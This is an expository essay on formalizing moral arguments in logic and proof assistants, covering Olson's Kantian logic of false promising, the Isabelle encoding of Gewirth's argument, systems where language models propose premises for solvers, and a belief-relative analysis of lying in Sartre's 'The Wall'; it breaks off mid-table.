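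Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, formalized the example in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (April 2026). His system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, uses the same practical reading of Kant as Singh's, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer serve its purpose once everyone acted on it. Olson wrote his proofs by hand and did not check them with a proof assistant. He claims that the logic can judge maxims without built-in moral intuitions, given enough non-moral background knowledge. For false promising, that knowledge consists of three premises. The third is much stronger than Kant's argument needs, and combined with one ordinary fact, it makes the logic forbid honest promises too.

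### Olson's logic

In Olson's example, Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of making a false promise to Jan. He writes a maxim as For(behaviour, purpose), so Karli's is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

Olson's maxims omit the circumstances that Singh's included, because he worries that people would tailor them to get the verdict they want. A mechanical substitution turns the maxim into a universal law. It replaces the agent and any other name in the purpose with "everyone", and the remaining names in the behaviour with "someone". Karli's maxim becomes the law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

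The argument needs four of Olson's rules:

- **R2.** If you will something, you do not will its opposite.
- **R3.** If one thing implies another and you will the first, you will the second.
- **R5.** If you act on a maxim, you do the act and will the purpose.
- **R6.** If you act on a maxim, the act causes the purpose.

The test for a maxim starts by supposing that the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law. The maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from this and the background facts, and permissible otherwise.

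### The proof and its three premises

| Premise | Formula (with Money for HasTravelMoney and Believes for BelievesPromise) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | ∃a (a ≠ karli ∧ Wills(a, Money(a))) | Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money |
| B2 | ∀a,b (Causes(Does(a, promise(b)), Money(a)) → Believes(b, promise(b))) | A promise brings money only if the person who hears it believes it |
| B3 | ∀b (Believes(b, promise(b)) → ∀c,d ¬Does(c, falsePromise(d))) | People believe promises only if nobody makes a false one |

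The proof goes like this:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, someone else wants travel money, so under the law that person makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills that someone makes a false promise.
2. By B3, if anyone makes a false promise, nobody believes promises. So Karli wills that nobody believes promises.
3. By B2, a promise that nobody believes brings no money. So Karli wills that her own false promise to Jan will not get her the money.
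4. By R2, she does not will that it will get her the money.
5. But Karli also wills her maxim. By R6 and R3, she therefore wills that her false promise will get her the money.
6. This contradicts step 4, so the maxim is impermissible.

Step 3 contains a slip. B2 applies to all people, but only to the act that Olson writes as "promise". He replaces "promise" with "falsePromise", citing the rule that whatever holds of everyone holds of each particular person. That rule lets him replace "everyone" with Karli's name, but not one kind of act with another. A proof assistant would have rejected the step. The fix is to make B2 cover every promise, honest or false, and the rest of this discussion assumes that it does.

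Without B3 there is no contradiction. All the other premises hold in a world where everyone who wants travel money lies and every lender believes the lie, so the logic would permit Karli's maxim. That is the right result, because the reason for the prohibition is gone. But the logic would also permit an agent with no information about trust to make false promises, which is awkward because Olson intends the logic for artificial moral agents.

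Olson defends B1 by saying that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her aims, which supports "someone else may want travel money" rather than "someone else does". This gap does not matter, because a shorter proof, which is not in Olson's paper, avoids B1. By R5, acting on the maxim means making a false promise, so in willing her maxim, Karli already wills that someone, namely herself, makes a false promise. The proof can then continue from step 2. It doesn't use the universal law either, because B3 is so strong that Karli's own lie is enough to destroy everyone's belief in promises, whatever would happen if others did the same.

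### An honest promise fails too

Suppose Karli intends to repay Jan. The following derivation uses Olson's rules but does not appear in his paper or elsewhere in the literature.

Add one fact to the background, that a man called Tom once made a false promise to a woman called Ann. By B3, nobody believes any promise. By B2, no promise brings anyone travel money. In Lean, with `Works a b` for "a's promise to b gets a the money", this part looks like this:

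```
theorem no_promise_works {Agent : Type}
    (Works FalsePromise : Agent → Agent → Prop)
    (Believes : Agent → Prop)
    (B2 : ∀ a b, Works a b → Believes b)
    (B3 : ∀ b, Believes b → ∀ c d, ¬ FalsePromise c d)
    (tom ann : Agent) (fact : FalsePromise tom ann) :
    ∀ a b, ¬ Works a b :=
  fun a b works => B3 b (B2 a b works) tom ann fact
```

Karli's maxim is now to make Jan an honest promise in order to have travel money. By R6 and R3, if she wills this maxim, she wills that her promise will get her the money. But the background facts now imply that no promise gets anyone the money, so by R3 she wills that too. R2 rules out willing both, so the honest promise is impermissible. Because of Tom's lie, it is now wrong for anyone to borrow travel money on a promise. The derivation does not use a universal law.

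One might blame R3 instead of B3. In standard modal logic, a rule like R3 applies only when the implication is a truth of logic. Olson also applies it to implications that depend on plain facts, as he must in step 1, which relies on B1. Without some limit, this leads to the absurd result that anyone who wills anything wills every truth, because any statement implies every true statement. If Karli is not now making a promise, she wills that she is not making one, and by R2 she cannot will to make one. The same argument would forbid every act that an agent is not already performing.

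R3 therefore needs a restriction, which might let it apply to general facts and past events but not to what the agent is doing now. That would block the absurd argument, but Karli's honest promise would still fail because Tom's lie is in the past. B3 needs to change regardless of any change to R3.

B2 and B3 together conflict with the well-known facts that some people have made false promises and that some people have got travel money by promising to repay it. Olson requires the background facts to be consistent, so anyone who keeps both premises has to leave out one of these facts.

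B3 goes wrong partly because its formula specifies who hears a promise but not who makes it. Under B3, Jan therefore cannot trust her sister while distrusting a stranger in a bar. B3 also doesn't require anyone to know about the false promise, so an undiscovered one made on another continent would stop Jan from believing her sister.

Olson's proof against murder uses a better premise at the same step. Karli's maxim is to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it, and the premise is that this works only if nobody murders Karli. A murder on another continent doesn't affect whether she keeps the job, so the proof does need the universal law, under which someone else who wants the job murders her for it.

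### Replacing "nobody" with "most"

Olson recognizes the general problem but does not draw the conclusion about honest promises. In discussing future work, he writes that promising survives "occasional defeats", and that the logic will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to express this because the usual "all" and "some" cannot. He credits the point about promising to Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006).

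With "most", B3 might become "people believe promises to repay only if most such promises are sincere". Tom's lie would then do no harm. But the proof against false promising would also fail, because B1 supplies only one other person who wants travel money, and one more false promise does not make most promises false. People also borrow for houses and cars, so most promises to repay might still be sincere even if everyone who wanted travel money lied.

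Counting only promises made to get travel money would help, but Olson's universal law would still require each person to make at least one false promise, so they could make nine honest ones as well. The repair needs both the new quantifier and a stronger universal law, under which every promise made for this purpose is false.

Powers also considers nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding premises never overturns a conclusion that already follows. A nonmonotonic logic can contain a rule such as "if someone promises to repay, conclude that the lender believes it, unless there is a sign that the promise is false". Tom's lie to Ann is not a sign that Karli is lying to Jan, so the rule would still apply to Karli. It would no longer apply if Jan knew that everyone in Karli's position lied.

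The programmer would still have to decide what counts as a sign, and that decision is itself a premise about trust. In the earlier paper *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers also worried that a consistency test may be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that are obviously contradictory. Olson avoids this by adding factual premises about the world, but those premises then have to be true.

### How many false promises a lender can afford

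Suppose a lender pays out 100 in return for a promise to repay 110. Sincere borrowers repay in full, false promisers repay nothing, and the lender cannot tell them apart. If a fraction p of the promises are false, the average repayment is 110 × (1 − p). The lender breaks even when this equals 100, at p = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

More generally, a lender who pays out 100 has to ask for a promise of 100/(1 − p) to break even:

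| Share of promises that are false | Average repayment on a promised 110 | Promise needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 100 |
| 5% | 104.50 | 105.26 |
| 9.1% | 100 | 110 |
| 20% | 88 | 125 |
| 50% | 55 | 200 |
| 90% | 11 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | No amount is enough |

B3 implies that belief ends as soon as the share of insincere promises rises above zero, but at 5% this lender still makes a profit. Sesardić points out that at 20% it would be reasonable to trust each promise, since each has a 0.8 probability of being sincere. He is right about belief, but the lender in the example would lose an average of 12 on each loan. She might reasonably believe Karli's promise and still refuse to lend at that interest rate. A premise about when lenders stop believing is therefore different from a premise about when they stop lending, and when they stop lending depends on the interest.

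Kant's argument does not need either threshold if universalizing the maxim makes every promise of the relevant kind false. A much weaker premise is then enough:

**If all such promises are false and lenders know it, no lender believes one.**

The new premise is weaker than B3, meaning that B3 implies it but it does not imply B3. If all such promises are false and someone makes one, then by B3 nobody believes any, which is what the new premise states. But the new premise does not cover a world in which 5% or 50% of promises are false, so it does not imply B3. Any evidence against the new premise would also be evidence against B3, whereas Tom's lie is evidence only against B3. The new premise is at least as probable as B3, and its defender has fewer possible counterexamples to address.

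The missing premise should be the weakest one that completes the proof and that people have some reason to believe whatever they think about false promising. The premise about lenders qualifies. To refute it, someone would have to find a lender who knows that every such promise is false and still believes this one. The logically weakest premise that would complete the proof is "if the other premises are true, Karli's maxim is impermissible", but it is useless because nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept it.

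Sesardić argues that a clever liar could persuade even a fully informed lender that his promise was the exception. But the lender would then no longer think that all such promises were false. The premise would still be true, though its condition would no longer hold.

Assuming the restriction on R3, the weaker premise also gives the right verdicts on Karli's two maxims. If everyone's promises for travel money are false and Jan knows it, Jan does not believe Karli, and the false promise fails. If Karli's maxim is to promise honestly, universalizing it does not make the promises false, so the premise does not apply. Tom's old lie does not change this, because one lie does not make all such promises false. For the same reason, Karli's own lie can no longer complete the proof, which now needs the universal law.

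### Whether lenders would know

The weaker premise applies only if lenders know that the promises are false, so the proof also needs a premise that they know this. Sesardić divides Kant's argument into four inferences. If everyone makes false promises when it suits them, then (1) there is no good reason to trust promises, so (2) everyone believes that there is no good reason to trust them, so (3) nobody trusts them, so (4) the practice of promising ends. Sesardić added the second inference, which Kant did not state, because unreliable promises cannot produce universal distrust until everyone realizes that they are unreliable.

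Kant's defenders have tried to explain how people would know about universal lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats universal lying as a law of nature and assumes that the law would be widely known. Sesardić quotes John Rawls as arguing that people learn from experience, so the law would become public knowledge. He also quotes Korsgaard as adding that laws of nature are eternal, so lenders would always have known.

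Sesardić objects that "widely known" does not mean "known to everyone", and that probably no law of nature is known to everyone. For example, people pay mediums to speak to the dead, although nobody can. Children would take time to learn how dishonest adults were, so there would always be someone left to deceive. He also cites a report that "Nigerian" email scams cost their victims over $12 billion in 2013, although most people laugh at them. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains that the absurd stories help the scammers because only the most gullible people reply.

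This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would believe a false promise, but Karli's maxim is about Jan. Her promise would fail if Jan knows not to believe it, even if many other people are gullible. This premise is easier to defend, but it supports a narrower prohibition. It would forbid Karli to deceive a well-informed lender but not a child, who surely needs the protection more.

A Kantian could instead build the knowledge into the test, so that willing a universal law means willing that everyone follows it and that everyone knows this. The existence of gullible people would then be irrelevant, because the test would concern an imagined world without them. The premise would become a definition, and its defender would need to show that this is the right way to understand Kant, rather than that lenders are well informed.

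Sesardić also questions whether all the promises would be false. He thinks a sensible version of the maxim is to make false promises when it serves one's interest, and even a swindler may repay a small loan to get a larger one later. Under that version, the universalized world falls somewhere in the middle of the table, so the weak premise would not apply and the argument would need a threshold after all.

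### Evidence about trust and default

Everyone knows that loans and false promises both exist, so B3 can be rejected without a survey of borrowers. The weaker premise is almost true by definition, given what it means to believe a promise, but an experiment could still test it. Researchers could tell participants in a lending game that every borrower's promise was false, then ask them to estimate how much each borrower would repay. In a second version, all the borrowers would start lying without any announcement. Researchers would record how many rounds lenders took to notice and what proportion never did, which would bear on the premise about knowledge.

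Default rates are harder to interpret because they do not directly measure how many promises were false. They include people who meant to repay but lost their jobs, and they leave out people who meant to cheat but paid because a court made them. A lender can still use default rates to set an interest rate.

The courts also create a difficulty for B2. Sesardić points out that a lender who trusts nobody may still lend if she expects to recover the money by legal action or threats. Suppose everyone who borrows 100 falsely promises to repay 110, but the courts force ten out of every eleven borrowers to pay in full. Legal costs aside, the lender gets back an average of 100 per loan and breaks even without believing anyone. B2 is more plausible for lenders who have no such remedy, so the most useful records would come from informal, unsecured loans, where the lender has little to rely on except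 the borrower's word.

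## Recovering the unstated premises of Gewirth's argument for universal rights

Kant's argument against false promising depended on a premise about lenders that he never stated. A careful reader could find it without a computer, but gaps in longer arguments are harder to spot. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* praises his work for making sense of our lives as agents "rationally committed to morality".

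In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL and identified several premises that he had left unstated. Isabelle accepts their proof, but one of the added premises is so strong that the same axioms also imply that everyone has a right to lack freedom and well-being. A weaker premise avoids this result, and it is the premise that a critic of Gewirth has most reason to reject.

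### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. He wanted to derive it from what agents must think about themselves, without assuming any moral principle. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller work from a summary by the philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, whose numbering skips some intermediate steps:

- **(1)** I act voluntarily for some purpose E.
- **(2)** E is good, in the sense that I value it.
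- **(3)** I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
- **(4)** My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
- **(5)** I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being.
- **(13)** Every agent has a claim right to their freedom and well-being.

A claim right gives other people duties. The formalization treats freedom and well-being as a single property, called "freedom" below. Gewirth held that the step from "I" to "every agent" is purely logical. If my reasoning relies only on the fact that I act, anyone else who acts can repeat it.

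### Why the logic needs both "I" and "ought"

"I am speaking now" is true whenever someone says it, but it is not a necessary truth, since the speaker could have kept quiet. The philosopher David Kaplan developed a logic for such sentences. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's version, a context consists of a speaker and the world the speaker is in. A sentence is indexically valid if, in every context, it is true at that context's world, even if it is false at other worlds.

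Gewirth's premises are meant to be true for any agent who states them. Every agent can truly say "I act for a purpose", but no agent had to exist, so treating the premises as true in every possible world would be too strong an assumption.

Obligation, by contrast, requires comparing possible worlds. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use José Carmo and Andrew Jones's deontic logic, in which a state of affairs can be obligatory only if it is possible but not necessary. The combined logic therefore evaluates each sentence at a context, which determines who "I" refers to, and at a world, which determines what happens. It also has an operator □ᴰ, read as "it is a priori that", for sentences that are true in every context at that context's world.

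### Two gaps and the countermodels that show them

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller built the theory up in stages and used Nitpick to check consistency at each one. At first, a model with one world was enough. After they added axioms that everyone could have freedom and could lack it, Nitpick found a model with two worlds but none with one. This is expected, because a person cannot both have and lack freedom in the same world.

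Consistent premises can still leave gaps in a proof, and one lies between "my freedom ought to be" and "nobody ought to interfere with my freedom". Gewirth relied on Kant's principle that ought implies can. That principle is already a theorem of this logic, but a small countermodel shows that it isn't enough to close the gap. The countermodels and repairs below come from working through the published axioms by hand, not from the literature.

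Suppose there are two worlds, and I have freedom in one and lack it in the other. Both worlds are possible from either one, so my freedom is always possible and nobody ever interferes with it. My freedom is obligatory, but non-interference is not, because nobody could fail to comply. By the formal definition, I have a right to my freedom only if non-interference is obligatory, so I have no such right in this model.

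Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose to repair the argument by adding the axiom "ought implies ought to can", which says that if something ought to be, it ought to be within reach. They support it with Gewirth's remark that if I ought to do something, my capacity to do it ought not to be interfered with. The axiom excludes the countermodel because "my freedom is within reach" can be obligatory only if my freedom could also be out of reach. It therefore implies that people can lose their freedom, although it seems to concern only the word "ought".

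The other gap concerns interference. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assume that someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is out of reach. They require this axiom to hold at every world, whereas their other axioms need only be indexically valid. They report in *Theory GewirthArgument*, the Isabelle source file, that their tools could neither prove nor disprove the argument when this axiom was only indexically valid.

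A counterexample with two worlds shows that the proof needs the stronger axiom or something in its place. In the speaker's own world she has freedom, and in the other she lacks it and cannot get it. The weaker axiom does not constrain the other world, so it allows that nobody there counts as interfering. Interference then happens in neither world, so non-interference cannot be obligatory and the speaker has no right. After adding the stronger axiom, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to check consistency again and found a model with one context, one individual and two worlds.

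### Which premises are definitions

Apart from the definitions of "agent" and "right", the argument rests on these premises:

| Premise | Origin | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| If I act for a purpose, it is good for me | Gewirth | Definition, since "good for me" means that I value it |
| If a purpose is good for me and I need something for it, that thing is good for me | Gewirth | Claim about what agents value |
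| Everyone needs freedom for every purpose | Gewirth | Close to a definition of "freedom and well-being" |
| Anyone who acts for a purpose in one context does so in every context | Added | Claim about agents |
| Whatever is possible ought to be, given that it is a priori good for someone | Added | Claim linking value to obligation |
| Everyone could have freedom and could lack it | Sharpened | Claim about the world |
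| If something ought to be, it ought to be within reach | Sharpened from "ought implies can" | Claim about obligation |
| Something is out of reach if and only if someone interferes with it | Added | Part definition, part claim about the world |

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present their axioms as "meaning postulates", which fix how the terms are used, but that description doesn't fit several of them. Gewirth's "prospective" agents could include a woman under a general anaesthetic, whereas the formal definition requires an agent to be acting for a purpose. The premise that agents act in every context is false of her, because she is not acting while anaesthetised.

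The premise about interference is plausible in one direction, since successful interference puts something out of reach. The converse implies that if an avalanche traps a skier, somebody must be interfering with him. The proof needs the converse only to ensure that interference is possible, so it could instead use the weaker and obviously true premise that somebody could interfere with a person's freedom.

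### The proof does not use "I act"

According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, the provers helped to "reveal and fix some (minor) issues" in Gewirth's argument. The premise that links value to obligation creates a larger one. In symbols it is:

◇φ → O⟨φ | □ᴰ Good(a, φ)⟩

In words, if φ is possible, then φ is obligatory given that φ is a priori good for a. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this the weakest implicit premise they could find. They apparently meant it to apply only to things that really are a priori good.

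But the logic also has a rule, `sem-5ab`, that a conditional obligation exists only if its condition and its content are both true at some world. "φ is a priori good for a" does not vary between worlds, so if it is true at one, it is simply true. The premise asserts the conditional obligation for every possible φ. It follows that everything possible is a priori good for everyone. In Lean, simplified to one speaker and one context, with `Good` for "a priori good for me", this takes two short steps:

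```
theorem possible_is_good {W : Type}
    (ob : (W → Prop) → (W → Prop) → Prop)
    (sem5ab : ∀ X Y, ob X Y → ∃ w, X w ∧ Y w)
    (Good Possible : (W → Prop) → Prop)
    (goodness3 : ∀ φ, Possible φ → ob (fun _ => Good φ) φ) :
    ∀ φ, Possible φ → Good φ :=
  fun φ h =>
    let ⟨_, good, _⟩ := sem5ab _ _ (goodness3 φ h)
    good
```

My lacking freedom is possible, so it is a priori good for me. The remaining steps of the published proof then derive a right from this. Since I could either have or lack freedom, my lacking it is obligatory. It therefore ought to be achievable, so nobody ought to interfere with it. By the formal definition, I have a right to lack freedom. By the same steps, I also have a right to your lacking freedom.

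Nitpick's consistency check could not reveal this, because the logic allows conflicting obligations. In the current version of *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) include a check showing that two obligations combine into an obligation to do both only if both can be fulfilled together. An obligation that I have freedom and an obligation that I lack it can therefore coexist without contradiction.

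The published proof depends on this fault. After step (3), it requires a purpose that is good for me. The obvious choice is the purpose E from step (2), but the proof instead cites `sem-5ab`, the possibility of freedom and the faulty premise. No later step cites "I act for a purpose" or "E is good for me", so Gewirth's starting point is an unused premise. The same steps would prove that every individual in the model has a right to freedom, whether or not they ever act.

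Requiring goodness before asserting the obligation fixes the fault:

◇φ ∧ □ᴰ Good(a, φ) → O⟨φ | □ᴰ Good(a, φ)⟩

This premise is weaker than the original, which implies it, but it still completes the proof. The premise about agents implies that if I act in one context, I act for some purpose in every context. In each context that purpose is good for me and I need freedom for it, so freedom is good for me in every context, which is what "a priori good" means. The repaired premise then makes my freedom obligatory. The rest of the proof is unchanged, but the proof now uses Gewirth's starting point.

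With this repair, the right to lack freedom no longer follows. A countermodel needs only two worlds, one better than the other, and one agent, who has freedom in the better world and lacks it in the worse. Only her freedom is good for her. Every premise holds in this model, and she has a right to freedom but no right to lack it. Isabelle could check the repair if one line of the source file were changed.

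The fault has some practical interest because András Kornai has proposed Gewirth's principle as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller note. A machine reasoning from the published axioms could derive a right to the opposite of whatever the principle protects.

### The main objection

Beyleveld (2011), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges "widespread scepticism" about Gewirth's claim that agents contradict themselves if they reject the principle. The step most open to doubt is the one from (4), needing something, to (5), having a right to it.

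Suppose Ann and Ben are crossing a desert and find one bottle of water. Ann needs it to do anything at all, so she values it, and as a matter of prudence she ought to have it. The same is true of Ben. This does not yet give either of them a reason to leave the bottle to the other. Ann can admit that Ben needs the water as much as she does and still deny that his need gives her a duty.

Gewirth replies that I cannot, as an agent, regard interference with my freedom as acceptable. He argues that if I ought to do something, then I ought to be free to do it "in the same sense and the same criterion". But if the criterion is my own good, then the judgement that others ought not to interfere is also about my own good, and it isn't clear why others should care about that.

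The formalization shows where this dispute enters the proof. "Good" has a parameter for the person for whom something is good, but "obligatory" has none for a person or standpoint. The added premise therefore leads from "good for Ann" to "ought to be" without recording that the "ought" came from Ann's interests. If "obligatory" did record this, the argument would prove only that for every agent x, by the standard of x's good, nobody ought to interfere with x. An egoist could accept that conclusion and still interfere with other people.

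Deriving duties for other people would require a further premise, such as that what ought to be by Ann's standard gives Ben a reason by his own standard, but that premise is close to what Gewirth set out to prove.

The formalization shows that anyone who accepts all the premises, with the repair, must accept the conclusion, but not that an agent who rejects the premise linking value to obligation contradicts herself. Without that premise, there is a model in which an agent acts and her freedom is a priori good for her, but she has no right to it because the world in which she lacks freedom ranks as better. To defend his claim of contradiction, Gewirth would need an independent argument that no agent can deny the premise, and calling it a meaning postulate does not provide one.

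The source file contains a weak theorem and a strong one. The weak theorem concludes that each agent can truly say "I have a right to my freedom". Ann could accept this without granting that Ben has a right. The strong theorem, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added in April 2019, concludes that from each agent's standpoint, every agent has a right. Its proof replaces the speaker with an arbitrary individual and otherwise repeats the steps of the weak proof. This works because "obligatory" does not specify whose standpoint it expresses, so the strong theorem also relies on the disputed step.

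### Language models that propose premises

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller thought up the missing premises themselves. Other researchers have automated this step by having a language model propose premises and a solver test whether the conclusion follows from them.

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) did this for everyday moral judgements. Its system, Logic-Explainer, gave GPT-3.5 a statement such as "I crushed the frog". The model named the norm that the act violated, such as care or fairness, and wrote premises connecting the two. It then translated the premises into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver tried to prove the violation. If the solver failed or derived a different violation, the system kept the premises from the solver's proof, if there was one, and asked the model for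 the missing ones.

For "I left from the prison without checking out", the model first generated two premises, which did not yield a proof. In the next round it generated seven, which led to a proof, and the system discarded the four that the proof did not use.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, replaced the Prolog solver with Isabelle/HOL and turned to everyday descriptions and school science. Their system, Faithful-Refiner, also tests whether the premises contradict each other, by replacing the conclusion with "False" and trying to prove it. When a proof fails, the system tells the model which step failed. The table gives the share of explanations that passed the solver before and after refinement, using the best of four models for Faithful-Refiner:

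| System and model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Explainer, GPT-3.5 | ETHICS, 166 easier statements | 40.4% | 65.1% |
| Logic-Explainer, GPT-3.5 | ETHICS, 145 harder statements | 31.7% | 55.2% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | e-SNLI, 100 examples | 41% | 95% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | QASC, 100 examples | 17% | 90% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | WorldTree, 100 examples | 7% | 73% |

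Logic-Explainer allowed three rounds of refinement and Faithful-Refiner up to ten. The tasks also differ, so the two systems' rates are not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare Faithful-Refiner with Explanation-Refiner, the system it improves on. Explanation-Refiner reached 69%, 38% and 31% on the three datasets with the same model.

Refinement also removed most of the unused premises. Among Logic-Explainer's valid explanations, the share with at least one unused premise fell from 86.6% to 4.6% on the easier statements and from 78.3% to 6.2% on the harder ones. Faithful-Refiner likewise keeps only the premises that Isabelle's proof uses.

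These gains did not make the moral judgements much more accurate. In Logic-Explainer, an explanation counts as valid if the solver derives the same violation that the model named, even if both are wrong. When Quan and colleagues compared the named violations with human labels, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, rose from 52.8 to 57.6 on the easier statements and only from 58.3 to 58.6 on the harder ones. Humans scored 85.1 and 83.4.

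Later work has generalised the method. *PEIRCE* (2025) offers a modular framework for this cycle of conjecture and criticism. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) applies a similar method to enthymemes, which are arguments with unstated premises. Its example is the argument that you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. Adding the premise "if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella" makes the inference valid, but adding "if the report predicts rain, you should rob a bank" would make it equally valid to conclude that you should rob a bank.

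*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to guide the search. In its system, ARGOS, the solver finds simple facts that already follow from the premises, and a language model proposes a rule that starts from one or two of them. If the model also rates the rule as relevant and consistent with common sense, the system adds it and tries again. With Llama 3 8B, ARGOS reached 81% accuracy on the logic dataset FOLIO, against 71% for a majority vote among 20 of the model's own answers. On the reading-comprehension dataset QUAIL, the figures were 82% and 68%.

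ARGOS can also answer by a vote when the solver finds no proof. With proofs alone, its accuracy on FOLIO fell to 59%, lower than with voting alone.

### A false premise that completes the proof

Logic-Explainer's frog example shows that a solver cannot check whether its premises are true. One of the system's rules is that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. The model supplied the premises that crushing is compression, that compression is a pushing force, and that a frog is an animal. None of these mentions harm, so the solver linked them to the rule by comparing word meanings. It scored "pushing force" as 0.823 similar to "physical harm", well above its threshold of 0.5, and therefore treated a pushing force as a case of physical harm.

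The verdict on crushing a frog is right, but the premise that every pushing force is physical harm is false. Pressing is compression and compression is a pushing force, so the same proof would lead to the same verdict on a vet who presses on a frog's chest to restart its heart. "Crush" would have been a better reason for the original verdict, but its similarity score was only 0.672. Similarity is a poor guide to implication in general. In another printed example, the solver gave "authority figure" and "disobedience to authority" a similarity score of 0.65.

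Isabelle does not match words in this way, but it would accept "every pushing force is physical harm" as an axiom. Quan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a premise such as "all animals are mammals" may complete a proof and still be false. Faithful-Refiner therefore uses a language model's world knowledge to check such generalizations. ARGOS relies on a similar judgement. Cotnareanu and colleagues reviewed 50 of its proposed rules by hand and found that its common-sense filter had classified 76% correctly. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the solver would still not catch them.

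For some premises there is not even agreement on what the filter should accept. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, consider whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. One person may assume that guests bring gifts unless told otherwise, and another that the host would have asked for them. Both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. The proposed method, PACS, samples many sets of background beliefs, proves an answer from each, and takes a majority vote. With K samples, the estimated probability that a claim c follows from the stated facts S is the share of belief sets L₁, …, L_K that prove it:

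P(c) ≈ (1/K) × (number of k for which S and L_k together entail c)

If 60 of 100 belief sets imply that you should bring a gift, the estimate is 0.6 and PACS outputs yes. This is a sensible way to predict what most people would conclude, although the sampled beliefs come from a language model rather than a survey. It is a much weaker test of a moral premise, because most people in a society may share a false belief.

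## Judging an agent by what it believes

If a guest brings no gift to a birthday party because he thinks the host wants none, he is not being rude, even if he is mistaken. This verdict is belief-relative because it depends on what he believed the host wanted, not on what the host did want.

Programs are convenient to judge by their beliefs because a programmer can look up what a program has stored as beliefs. Researchers have used this to judge lies and to verify the choices of an unmanned aircraft. But a program that provably makes the most ethical choice given its beliefs can still cause a crash if one of those beliefs is false.

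### Two lies about a hiding place

Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, built a system that judges what people say by both their beliefs and the facts. Their example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), set in the Spanish Civil War. Fascist soldiers, the Falangists, are interrogating Pablo, an anarchist, about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. In the paper's simplified version, Pablo first names Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. When the Falangists press him again, he names the cemetery, still meaning to mislead them. But Ramon has moved there, and they find him and kill him.

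The system uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds every set of conclusions that the rules support. A rule can have exceptions, which suits norms such as "do not lie unless the listener has forfeited the truth". Here, each set describes one action Pablo could take and its consequences.

One list of statements contains Pablo's beliefs, and another contains the facts. The lists differ on only two points. Pablo believes that Ramon is at the family's house, when Ramon is in fact at the cemetery. Pablo also believes that the Falangists would find Madrid a credible answer, which is not in the list of facts.

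The same causal rules apply to both lists. If Pablo names a place and the Falangists find it credible, they search it. If Ramon is there, they kill him. If Ramon is not there, they harm Pablo for lying, unless Pablo has escaped, which he can do only while they are searching Madrid. The rules yield the consequences Pablo expects when applied to his list, and the actual consequences when applied to the facts.

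The two lists also classify each statement. It is honest if it matches Pablo's beliefs and true if it matches the facts. Icard and colleagues call "Madrid" an objective lie because it is dishonest and false, and "the cemetery" an erroneous lie because it is dishonest but true.

### What each moral theory concludes

The system applies five moral tests. The ones labelled "principialism" follow Benjamin Constant, whom Kant was answering in his essay on lying. Constant held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it.

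| Theory | What it requires | "Madrid" | "Cemetery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | Never lie and never enable a killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Principialism 1 | Do not lie, except to someone who does not deserve the truth | Permitted | Permitted |
| Principialism 2 | Do not lie, unless honesty would have worse expected results | Permitted | Permitted |
| Consequentialism 1 | Do what has the best expected results | Permitted | Forbidden |
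| Consequentialism 2 | Do what has the best actual results | Permitted | Forbidden |

Both versions of principialism also forbid statements that the speaker expects to enable a killing.

Consequentialism 1 forbids "the cemetery" only because the program compares it with everything else Pablo could do. Icard and colleagues also judge each statement in isolation, assuming that Pablo cannot stay silent or escape. Under that assumption, consequentialism 1 permits both lies.

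The consequentialist verdicts are easy to reproduce by hand. A killing counts as −4 and harm to Pablo as −3. The paper prints only some of its rules for harm, but it lists refusing to answer and making a statement that is not credible among the causes. The totals below assume that each of these leads to one harm. The last column shows a variant of the story, discussed later, in which the Falangists actually find Madrid credible.

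| Pablo's answer | By his beliefs | By the facts | By the facts, if Madrid is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
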